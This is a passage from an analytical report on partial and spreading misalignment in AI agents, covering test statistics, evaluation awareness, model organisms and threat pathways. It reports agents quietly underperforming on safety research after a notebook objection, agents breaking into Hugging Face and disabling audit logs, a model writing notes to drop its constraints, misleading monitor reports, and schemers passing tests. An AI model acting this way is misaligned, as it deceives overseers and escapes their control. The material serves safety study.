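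Redwood Research also argues that staff might not see early attempts fail. A misaligned instance with no good opportunity might not try, so the attempts that do occur could be concentrated where they are likely to succeed. Redwood grants that an instance whose goal concerns only its current task might take more risks, since it can't wait for a better chance.

Redwood Research found that Anthropic was the only developer, among those whose reports it looked at, that had explicitly discussed the spread of misalignment for a particular model. Anthropic's overall assessment did not reflect that discussion. Redwood asked Anthropic to add a risk pathway for spread and to stop assuming that a model's motives at the start of deployment will last.

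### How to tell spread from coincidence

When ten instances misbehave in the same way, one may have influenced the other nine, or all ten may have reacted independently to the same situation because they are copies that share a trigger. A developer needs to know which happened, because cutting the connections between instances only prevents them from influencing each other. Counting independent reactions as spread also makes the estimate of R too high.

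An obvious way to test whether messages lead agents to misbehave is to remove the messages and run the agents again. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, did this with agents in a simulated software job. The rules required the agents to leave an audit log switched on, but they switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. For each message, Chidichimo measured how much removing it reduced the model's leaning towards the violation, and how much the message contributed by itself. Chidichimo then repeated the decision in 485 cases that suited the analysis. The agents broke the rule 98 percent of the time with all the messages present, and 9 percent of the time without the messages that the method picked out.

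So the messages made a large difference, and in 74 percent of these cases, the messages picked out included one from another agent. But in 61 percent of the cases, any one of several messages would have been enough. When Chidichimo removed only the most influential message in those cases, 93 percent of decisions still broke the rule. An investigator who deletes one suspicious message and sees no change therefore shouldn't conclude that the behaviour arose separately.

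### A model's instructions to itself

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), an unreleased research model added instructions to its own notes that it should disregard its normal constraints and be "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots."

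Agents on long jobs often rely on such notes because a context holds a limited amount of text, and when it fills up, the agent has to continue from a summary. What the model writes in one context then affects how it starts the next. Anthropic's April report gives this as one of the two conditions under which context-dependent misalignment could become coordinated across contexts.

The notes are good evidence that a model produced something that could pass misbehaviour on, but they don't establish that this happened. The same model was doing the same job before and after the break, so it might have dropped its constraints again without the notes. OpenAI could test this by restarting the job from the same point many times, with and without the added instructions.

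### An objection in a shared notebook

Anthropic's August risk report describes a case in which the behaviour that spread was arguably well meant. As part of its safety research, the company had several agents searching for new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. One agent became concerned that the work amounted to finding ways past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to refine known methods instead of looking for new ones. It recorded this decision in the agents' shared notebook, and other agents then made the same choice.

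The automatic scores looked normal. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic learned of the refusals three days later, when somebody read the notebook. He has some sympathy for Claude, because a method for making models misaligned could do harm as well as good. He guesses that the process failed, and perhaps some trust did too, but not Claude's alignment. Still, he thinks a model that objects should refuse openly rather than quietly do less.

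The order of events suggests that the first agent's note influenced the others. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the agents had the same task and training, so the others could easily have thought of the objection independently. The others may also have been vaguely reluctant already, and the note may have turned that reluctance into a definite policy. Anthropic could test the note's influence by giving new agents the same task and a copy of the notebook without the objection or any later entries that repeat it.

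Whatever its cause, the episode counts against the argument that people would notice. The channel was in plain text and belonged to Anthropic, and the agents had stated their decision openly, yet people still took three days to notice. According to the February report, some harms become irreversible after about that long.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, is the most detailed account of their behaviour. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them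 joined the attack.

Agents seem to have started setting up message boards independently several times. They had been using an earlier board in June, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it replaced the host system. By 8 July, new agents had started two more. The agent that founded the main one didn't know about the other, and neither board can have grown out of the erased messages.

The agents' situation explains much of this. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's tasks could not be completed in the permitted way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. Training may also explain some of it, since OpenAI says its agents had used such boards in training since May. Agents therefore still had reasons to create another channel after the board was erased.

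The attack itself did spread through the board. Many agents there had already spent a day or more trying other ways to fool the test's scoring. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it and posted the result. That day, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. The tasks had been just as impossible the day before, so this news must account for most of the change.

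Most of the agents probably already had the motive before they got a plan from the board. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, though they didn't check its work closely. It found that 97 wanted to learn about the scoring, which agents on the board had been trying to do for days. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. A few agents held back on ethical grounds, and one decided not to take part.

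A smaller episode shows how easily an observer could mistake coincidence for copying. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first. Hours after that, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied it. Someone who saw only the three mailboxes would probably have thought the second was also a copy, but Wijk and colleagues could tell the difference because they had the agents' reasoning.

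These agents mostly wanted to pass a test, not to pursue the kind of long-term goal that Redwood Research has in mind. But they recruited one another energetically, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One reluctant agent apparently gave in after another pressed it to keep a promise. A shared problem can evidently lead agents to recruit one another, so misalignment may be able to spread without an ambitious goal.

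Influence was also very uneven. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. A developer who estimated R from typical agents would have missed most of that agent's effect. The spread was also fast, with 53 agents posting within three hours of the board's first message.

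About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Using a different model as the monitor therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be unaffected by what it reads. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on Sol to read the transcripts because there was far too much text for three people. They worried that the transcripts might make collusion more salient to Sol, though they didn't catch it lying.

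The investigators did find that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another instance of Sol to look again, it suggested that the first instance might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

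## What testing can show about how rare the misalignment is

The branching model started with an AI that was misaligned in one context out of 100,000. To estimate this rate for a real AI, a developer has to rely on the tests and investigations in its alignment assessment. If a model misbehaves often, tests will reveal this fairly quickly. It takes far more tests to establish that a model almost never misbehaves, and no number is enough if the tests leave out the contexts that trigger the misbehavior.

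### Why pervasive misalignment is easier to find

In its April report, Anthropic describes pervasive misalignment as more dangerous than misalignment limited to some contexts, but easier to detect. It is more dangerous partly because a model that is misaligned almost everywhere will still be misaligned when a rare chance to do great harm comes up. But the model would also have to hide its misalignment in almost every test, which makes detection easier.

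Current models are not very good at hiding things. Anthropic gave several of them a secret password, told them never to reveal it, and had another model try to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent models kept the secret reliably. However, the password was in the prompt, which may make it harder to hide than a goal learned in training.

A partly misaligned model can pass most tests without concealing anything. If testers offer it power or threaten to shut it down while its trigger is absent, it will behave well because it is aligned in those situations. Anthropic therefore regards its audits as weaker evidence about narrow misalignment than about pervasive misalignment. For narrow misalignment, it relies more on monitoring and on trial use by its own staff.

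Let *f* now be the share of test inputs on which misaligned computation runs, and *v* the chance that this computation produces something a tester would notice. The chance that *m* independent tests reveal the misalignment is:

1 − (1 − *fv*)^*m*

The table applies this to four invented models, each of which goes through 2,000 tests.

| Model | *f* | *v* | Chance that the tests reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
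| Pervasive, hides badly | 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| Pervasive, hides well | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Partial, overt, fairly common trigger | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 86% |
| Partial, overt, rare trigger | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2% |

Pervasive misalignment is easier to find than misalignment limited to some contexts only if the model hides it badly. A schemer that revealed its misalignment in one of every 100,000 tests would be as hard to catch as a model whose trigger appeared that rarely.

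The table assumes that the partly misaligned models misbehave overtly, and Anthropic gives a reason to think they might. Training penalises misconduct that the graders can see, so a misaligned pattern of behaviour that comes up in training and survives is probably hard to spot. Training has not penalised a pattern that never came up, so that pattern may be blatant when it appears. For example, the models finetuned on insecure code openly endorsed extreme views once the trigger was present.

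Blatant misconduct helps testers only if someone is watching when it happens, and a model might also hide its misconduct out of a habit it learned elsewhere. Anthropic tries not to grade its models' private reasoning, so that they don't learn to make it look better. But during Mythos Preview's training, an error gave the grading code access to this reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model.

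Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged it very unlikely that there was severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. For context-dependent misalignment, it claimed only that the expected harm was low, and acknowledged that some forms might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expected. Mowshowitz agrees that the harm is probably low, but thinks the arguments for this are weak and rest mostly on past experience.

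### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each use, and a developer runs *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, the developer can set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so:

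*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were any higher, more than 95 percent of such sets of *n* tests would include at least one failure.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
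| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower that limit to a single failure, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

Some real misconduct is too rare for any ordinary set of tests to detect. Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules to get around technical obstacles. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model was dishonest about this, or tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002 percent of its responses. A random sample of 10,000 responses would have had at most a 2 percent chance of including any such case.

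A short series of tests can miss even a common failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. At that rate, five runs in a row would include no unsanctioned actions about 31 percent of the time. AISI would have needed 13 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once, even with a test that happened to bring it out.

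The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the graders notice every failure. If a developer runs 20 scenarios 500 times each, it has 10,000 results but only 20 scenarios. If each scenario either contains a trigger or doesn't, the rule puts the share that contain one below only about 15 percent. If the graders miss half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Such misses happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search that overlooked the January incident relied on an agent to find the relevant transcripts.

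For partial misalignment, the most important restriction is that the limit applies only to the kind of input tested. Suppose one test in 10,000 involves code that controls who may log in. A developer with 10,000 clean tests has tested the model on login code about once, and knows almost nothing about how it behaves there. If the developer instead divided the tests evenly among 100 kinds of work, each kind would get 100 tests, and the limit for each would be about 3 percent. Testing more kinds of input makes the tests more likely to include the trigger, but leaves less evidence about each kind.

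Developers need far fewer tests to show that the cover-up probability *c* is low enough, because a copy can be a better monitor than the alternative even if *c* is fairly high. In the earlier example, *c* only had to be below one third. If copies reviewed eight harmful changes and reported every one they recognised, a developer could be 95 percent confident that *c* was below that limit, because a copy that covered up a third of the time would pass all eight reviews only about 4 percent of the time. But this test works only if the author made those changes because of its own trigger and the reviewer sees whatever a reviewer normally sees. If the testers plant back doors in ordinary code, they learn only how a reviewer behaves when the trigger is absent.

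### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Developers can get more information from the same number of prompts by estimating how likely each one is to produce a given bad behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries, a single test will almost certainly miss it, but the prompt's estimated probability still contributes to the forecast of rare behaviour.

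The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). At high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to rarer prompts.

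If the worst prompt in a set produces the behaviour with probability 10^−*k*, each tenfold increase in the set's size multiplies *k* by the same fraction. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in a million tries (*k* = 6) and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (*k* = 4), the fraction is two thirds. The forecast for larger sets is then as follows.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
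|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

The forecasts were fairly accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

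Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In the cases where no tested instructions had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecast probability of that answer under the worst instructions was off by 0.14 on average. Forecasts of how common such instructions would be were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does on a real job.

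The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. This may be roughly true of a chat service whose users ask much the same things every month. It is less likely when instances of the model write one another's inputs, or when a company gives its agents a new tool. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep updating the forecast during deployment, which should make it less vulnerable to such changes.

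A sharp trigger would be a problem for the forecast even if the mix of inputs never changed. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a formatting instruction that appears in one prompt out of 50,000. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 2 percent chance of including that instruction. If the test set doesn't include it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and extrapolating from them doesn't reveal the misbehavior. The forecast has a better chance if the trigger is gradual. GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code was sometimes misaligned on ordinary prompts and more often on prompts worded like its training tasks, so prompts that partly resembled those tasks might have given a warning. Researchers could test this by running the forecast on models whose triggers they already know.

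### Audits of models trained to misbehave

Developers can test their audits on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Anthropic's most recent exercise before April used one that put bugs and flaws into code, but only after it had worked across several contexts with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, which the researchers had chosen because it would be hard to find, though they hadn't trained the model to keep quiet about it.

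Anthropic's monitoring caught the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its training monitors flagged the data used to create the model. The company also says its staff weren't using models in a way that would trigger the behaviour, so a real model with this fault would do no harm unless that use changed. This is only modestly reassuring, because Anthropic considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, and a new tool could be enough to create them.

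Audits had succeeded in Anthropic's earlier exercises. In one, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work. The models also sabotaged other coding jobs in a similar format, to a lesser degree, but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. An automated auditing agent tested these three models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

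The auditing agent identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote an overall report. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. If misalignment is partial, most transcripts will be fine and the average will look fine too, so auditors should pay most attention to the worst cases.

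Even if all of those transcripts had been clean, the rule of three would still have given an upper limit of 0.14 percent on the rate of misbehaviour. Counting transcripts with the same starting instruction as one test would raise that limit to 0.43 percent. Both limits would apply only to the situations the auditing agent invented, not to Anthropic's real work.

A model can also fail as a monitor without anyone intending it to. In one transcript, one of the harmless models, which nobody had trained to sabotage anything, gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman found no other clear cases of sabotage by that model, and these experimental models were generally less well behaved than the ones Anthropic sells.

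The other successes vary in how much they prove. In one exercise, people found and explained a fault that researchers had worked hard to disguise in a small model. In another, the automated method recognised all four models from the research on natural emergent misalignment as worse than their comparison models. It also found seven of the ten odd habits that models had been given through a prompt. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which an auditor could easily mistake for lack of ability.

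The successful audits differed from the failed one mainly in whether the auditors happened to create the conditions for misbehaviour. They could easily invent a coding task at Anthropic, but they were much less likely to have a model work through several contexts with one memory file, because most test scenarios start afresh. Success against a dozen model organisms with easy triggers would therefore give a developer little evidence about a model with a hard one.

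### Searching for the trigger

Auditors can search for triggers instead of waiting for one to come up by chance. They can have another model invent scenarios, use an algorithm to adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves, or finetune the model to bring out hidden behaviour. A candidate trigger is easy to check, since the auditors only have to run the model on it, but it is hard to find among all the possible inputs.

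Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can turn up inputs so strange that nobody would ever use them, and can miss a real problem by looking in the wrong place. With enough effort, a search can get almost any model to say something bad, so a successful search doesn't prove that the model has a misaligned goal. The result is more worrying if the input could plausibly come up in ordinary work and similar inputs have the same effect.

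A developer can also search the training data for the source of the trigger. Anthropic tested part of its training monitoring on datasets from earlier studies of emergent misalignment, and the monitor reliably detected all of them. It also flagged about 90 percent of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to count as a severe problem. It missed one of the others because an inoculation prompt had described the hack as permitted. This gap matters because inoculation prompts can themselves become triggers. The approach also can't find misalignment that leaves no visible trace in the data. Anthropic thinks its models' tendency to blackmail people in simulated jobs came from pretraining, the early stage when a model learns from a huge body of text, and that later training didn't suppress it enough.

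Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour from early versions of Mythos Preview during trial use, when its own staff gave them complex work, rather than in its evaluations. But ordinary work is less varied than a good set of tests and contains fewer extreme situations, so trial use is a poor way to find misalignment that only a crisis triggers.

Once auditors find a trigger, developers can train the model to behave well on that input. Like safety training on chats, this may remove the bad behaviour there but leave it intact elsewhere. Anthropic tries to avoid this by writing training data that differ from the test that exposed the problem, and by never training directly on its audits or monitors.

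### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods become less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported in the system card published with Mythos 5 in June that the model often showed this awareness and did not always mention it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that by August the company thought its models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believed.

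The best recent figures come from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness had done so in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

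Discarding 43 percent of the tests would do little harm by itself. A developer with 10,000 clean tests would have 5,700 left, and the limit from the rule of three would rise from 3 to about 5 in 10,000. But the discarded tests may be the ones that matter most, since dramatic, high-stakes scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise as tests. The tools may also miss some cases where the model recognises a test. Mowshowitz adds that evaluation awareness undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, because only such a model has a strong reason to use what it has noticed.

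Believing that it's being tested can also make a model behave worse. During its attack on real systems, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks the model's actions were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet, so what a model writes about being tested isn't a reliable guide to what it actually believes.

Evaluation awareness makes partial misalignment and concealed pervasive misalignment look alike in tests. A model with an obscure trigger passes because the trigger is absent. A model that is misaligned only when it sees signs of real use passes because those signs are absent. A model that schemes in all contexts passes because it notices the test and behaves well.

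More clean tests don't help distinguish a model with an obscure trigger from a schemer that can pass every test. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its model is aligned, a 20 percent chance that it is misaligned in a way that tests would expose, an 8 percent chance that it has an obscure trigger, and a 2 percent chance that it is such a schemer. A large number of clean tests eliminates the second possibility. The chance that the model is aligned rises to 87.5 percent, but the chance of an obscure trigger also rises, to 10 percent, and the chance of a schemer rises to 2.5 percent. The trigger is still four times as likely as the schemer.

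A model's reasoning can sometimes provide the missing evidence. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, an employee pressed one of the saboteurs to release a model outside the company without permission. It correctly refused, but in its reasoning it had considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. A grader who saw only the refusal would have given it the top score. The model was misaligned mainly in work for Anthropic, but there it reasoned as a pervasive schemer would.

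Researchers can also suppress a model's internal representations of being tested, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic did this to Mythos Preview, the model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview is not a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real. But Anthropic hasn't shown that the method would reliably expose such a model, and didn't use it in its most realistic tests, some of which included copies of Anthropic's real codebases. Even if the method exposed misbehaviour, it wouldn't distinguish a schemer from a model whose trigger is the appearance of real use, because suppression would change both models' behaviour in the same way.

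A schemer could also pass tests without recognising them, by misbehaving at random on one occasion in a million. It would have a 99 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, and its record would look just like that of a model with a very rare trigger. To check whether its models could do this, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could manage it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness and a method for using it. In more realistic conditions, none of the models ever took the action. They may have done badly on purpose, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely. If they were really trying, a one-in-a-million failure by a model of that generation is more likely to come from a rare trigger than from a schemer choosing to misbehave that rarely.

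## Which threats a partly misaligned model could carry out

The harm a partly misaligned model could do depends on which tasks it is misaligned on, so a developer could not predict it from the frequency of misalignment alone. Most of an agent's work at a software company, such as fixing broken tests, renaming files and answering questions about code, gives it little chance to do serious harm. A few tasks give it a much greater chance, such as rewriting the program that controls who may log in, or analysing the experiment that decides whether a new safeguard works. A model misaligned only on those few tasks could do nearly as much damage as one misaligned everywhere, and far more than one misaligned only when it renames files.

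### Weighting each context by the harm it allows

In its April report, Anthropic estimates separately how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Both vary from one context to another. For a task x, let q(x) be its share of the model's work, m(x) the chance that the model is misaligned in it, and h(x) the harm a misaligned instance would do there on average, given the safeguards in place. The expected harm per task is:

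Σ q(x) m(x) h(x)

For a pervasively misaligned model, m is 1 in every task, so the sum is Σ q(x) h(x). Dividing the partly misaligned model's sum by this one gives the share of the pervasive model's risk that remains if the misalignment is partial.

Suppose a model does 100,000 tasks, and 20 of them offer equally serious opportunities for harm while the rest offer none. If the model is misaligned in 100 of the tasks, or 0.1 percent, the remaining risk depends on how many of the 20 are among those 100.

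| Serious opportunities among the 100 affected tasks | Share of the pervasive model's risk that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 100% |

If the trigger were unrelated to harm, the affected tasks would contain 0.02 serious opportunities on average, and 0.1 percent of the risk would remain. The fraction of inputs matches the fraction of risk only in that case. In general, the average of m times h is E[m]E[h] + Cov(m, h), the same formula that applied to authors and reviewers. A positive covariance means that the model tends to be misaligned where it can do more harm.

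A company also increases its risk when it gives its agents a larger number of important jobs, even if the model is misaligned no more often than before. If each of these jobs has an independent 0.1 percent chance of coinciding with misalignment, there is a 2 percent chance that at least one of 20 does, but a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 does.

Nobody can measure h precisely. Anthropic's risk pathways stop at conditions that would make a later catastrophe more likely, so to estimate h for a back door, a developer has to guess how useful the back door would be to a stronger model next year. But a rough ranking by h is enough for many decisions. For example, a developer who knows that the login program matters more than file names can test and monitor work on the login program first.

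### Whether a narrow fault would coincide with the best opportunities

In April, Anthropic gave two main reasons for expecting partial misalignment to do less harm. A model that is misaligned on a narrow range of inputs may never be misaligned when it has a really good opportunity to cause harm. It will also be less able to combine actions across contexts, either by adding up many small harms or by doing something minor that makes something worse possible later.

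Suppose a scheme needs three instances, each working on a different task, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being misaligned. If their misalignment is independent, all three will be willing to take part one time in a billion. If the same trigger reaches all three, the probability rises to one in a thousand. Three copies of a model that schemes in every context would always be willing. An instance that can influence what later instances read, for example through shared notes, can also raise the probability above one in a billion.

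Anthropic doubts its own first reason, because the situations that look like good opportunities for a harmful act may also be the ones that make a model inclined to commit it. This seems quite plausible. In the labelling study by Lynch and colleagues, Mythos Preview misreported refusals mainly when its answer could affect how another model was trained, so the chance to influence something was itself the trigger. By contrast, the formatting instruction that brought out the Hitler persona had no connection with opportunity. A developer who finds one trigger of each kind should worry much more about the one tied to opportunity, even if the other comes up more often.

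A person who secretly corrupts the training data could also make the trigger coincide with a good opportunity for harm, by choosing a trigger that appears only in the most sensitive work. Anthropic expects such narrowly targeted behaviour to be especially difficult to catch. For misalignment that arises by accident, it thinks the main danger is in pathways that need only rare misconduct, if a trigger happens to coincide with a good opportunity. It expects such coincidences to be rare but possible.

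Anthropic is somewhat reassured because it tried the model on its staff's real work, which probably included opportunities relevant to every pathway. It thinks most of the remaining risk of this kind would come from changes in how staff use the model, such as a new internal tool. This reasoning is sound for common opportunities but less convincing for rare ones, such as one that arises twice a year.

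A misaligned instance also has to recognise a good opportunity and exploit it without getting caught. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt hidden side tasks only if it was confident of going unnoticed, the model attempted only one task in SHADE-Arena and succeeded at it about 35 percent of the time. On a second set of tasks, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't reliably choose when to act, though neither set closely matched the real opportunities that worry the company.

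### The pathways and how much misconduct each needs

In February, Anthropic listed eight pathways to severe harm. Its April report on Mythos Preview left out the two that involved outside organisations, because few outsiders had access to the model, and rated the factors that reduced the risk from the other six. For each of the six, the table gives two of those ratings: how much reassurance Anthropic drew from the model's probable lack of inclination to try, and how much it drew from monitoring and related safeguards. The table's second column is a rough estimate based on what each pathway involves.

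| Pathway | Misconduct needed | Lack of inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | Very many simple acts | Moderate | Weak |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | One or a few well-chosen acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Back doors in code to help future misaligned models | One or a few skilled acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Few or many acts, depending on the data | Moderate | Weak |
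| Escaping from the company and operating independently | A few difficult acts, then continued operation | Moderate | Weak |
| Persistent rogue deployment inside the company | A few acts, then continued concealment | Weak | Weak |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | As for research inside the company | Not rated | Not rated |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | From one act to many, depending on the decision | Not rated | Not rated |

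Partial misalignment reduces risk most for threats that require very many acts spread over ordinary work, and much less for threats that require only one. The difficulty of the acts also matters, because a model could commit a simple act even if its misalignment were crude and its planning poor.

In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against pathways that required long, reliable and undetected work, and weaker reassurance against easier ones. That reassurance came largely from the models' limited capabilities, so it weakens as they improve. A model's tendency not to pursue a pathway could last longer than its inability to do so, but it is harder to establish.

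### Slightly worse work on safety research

A model could hold back safety research in small ways. It could write buggy code, take longer than necessary over experiments, pursue unpromising ideas or give false answers to small questions, such as what is causing a bug. Anthropic thinks it would have to do this very often to have a significant effect. It would also have to keep its safety research close enough in quality to its other work that people didn't investigate.

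A model that is misaligned in one research task out of a thousand can't do much damage by sabotaging those tasks. Even if it ruins all of them, the developer loses only 0.1 percent of the work. The developer can therefore relax the rule against using copies to check routine research. A second copy that repeats a sample of experiments will usually do so honestly, whereas a copy of a pervasive schemer might underperform in the same way as the original.

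The developer still needs to compare the model's safety research with its work on similar problems elsewhere, because safety research might itself trigger the misalignment. If safety research makes up one percent of the model's work, the model could be misaligned on only that one percent and still underperform on every safety project. Something close to this happened at Anthropic, where agents quietly did less on a training-data project after one of them recorded an objection in a shared notebook. They were objecting to one kind of safety research.

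Anthropic's main protection against selective underperformance is that its researchers pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. They might overlook rare and minor underperformance, which would do little harm, but they would probably notice any that was bad enough to matter. People also check important results. Anthropic therefore expects that, on projects that are some employee's main priority, selective underperformance would not lead it to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about the whole project or more than quadruple the time needed to carry out a particular experiment correctly. A fourfold increase is still large, and Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as people rely more on the models.

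Monitoring is less useful against underperformance because a model can do slightly worse work without writing down a reason. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic would probably catch deliberate underperformance over time, but he doubts it would catch a model that lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. Low motivation wouldn't require a plan or a hidden goal, so a search for signs of scheming could easily miss it.

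### A single act of sabotage

Suppose an agent analyses the one experiment that will decide whether the company can rely on a new monitor. If the trigger for its misalignment is present and it falsifies the result, the company may use a bad monitor for months, even if the agent is honest in the other 99.9 percent of its work. Anthropic notes that most of the harm from undermining important research may come from rare opportunities like this.

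A developer also has fewer chances to catch sabotage that happens only in some contexts. If monitors read a random 10 percent of transcripts and always recognise sabotage, they will almost certainly catch at least one of 100 separate acts, but they will catch a single act only 10 percent of the time. Anthropic's estimate that monitoring gives moderate protection on this pathway therefore depends on whether monitors cover the work that matters. Ordinary checks for mistakes help less, and Anthropic rated the protection from its own limited trust in the model as only weak.

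The developer can check a partly misaligned model's analysis by giving the raw data to a fresh copy of the model and having it repeat the analysis without seeing the first agent's account. This could expose the sabotage if the trigger was in the first agent's instructions or its hours of earlier work. The check would be nearly worthless with a model that schemes in every context, since the copy would have the same reason to falsify the result.

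Using a copy won't help if the importance of the decision is the trigger and the copy knows what the decision is. In the labelling study, changing only the stated consequence of the label greatly changed how often Mythos Preview got the label wrong, which suggests that a developer could not tell the copy what depends on its analysis. But a capable model may work this out from the data, so a person should still check any result that would lead the company to remove a safeguard, preferably with help from a different model.

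### Copies running without oversight

In a persistent rogue deployment, instances of a model keep running on the company's own computers, outside its normal monitoring and permissions. An agent might start one by launching a job that runs more copies of itself. Misalignment in a single context could be enough to start the deployment, but it will last only if the new copies keep it going and nobody reports it.

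Partial misalignment makes such a deployment less stable in principle, because an aligned copy might stop or tell somebody, which a pervasive schemer wouldn't do. But the instance that launches the other copies also writes their instructions, so it can pass on whatever made it misaligned or give them an innocent explanation that they have no reason to doubt. Copies given an innocent explanation might do harmful work without being misaligned.

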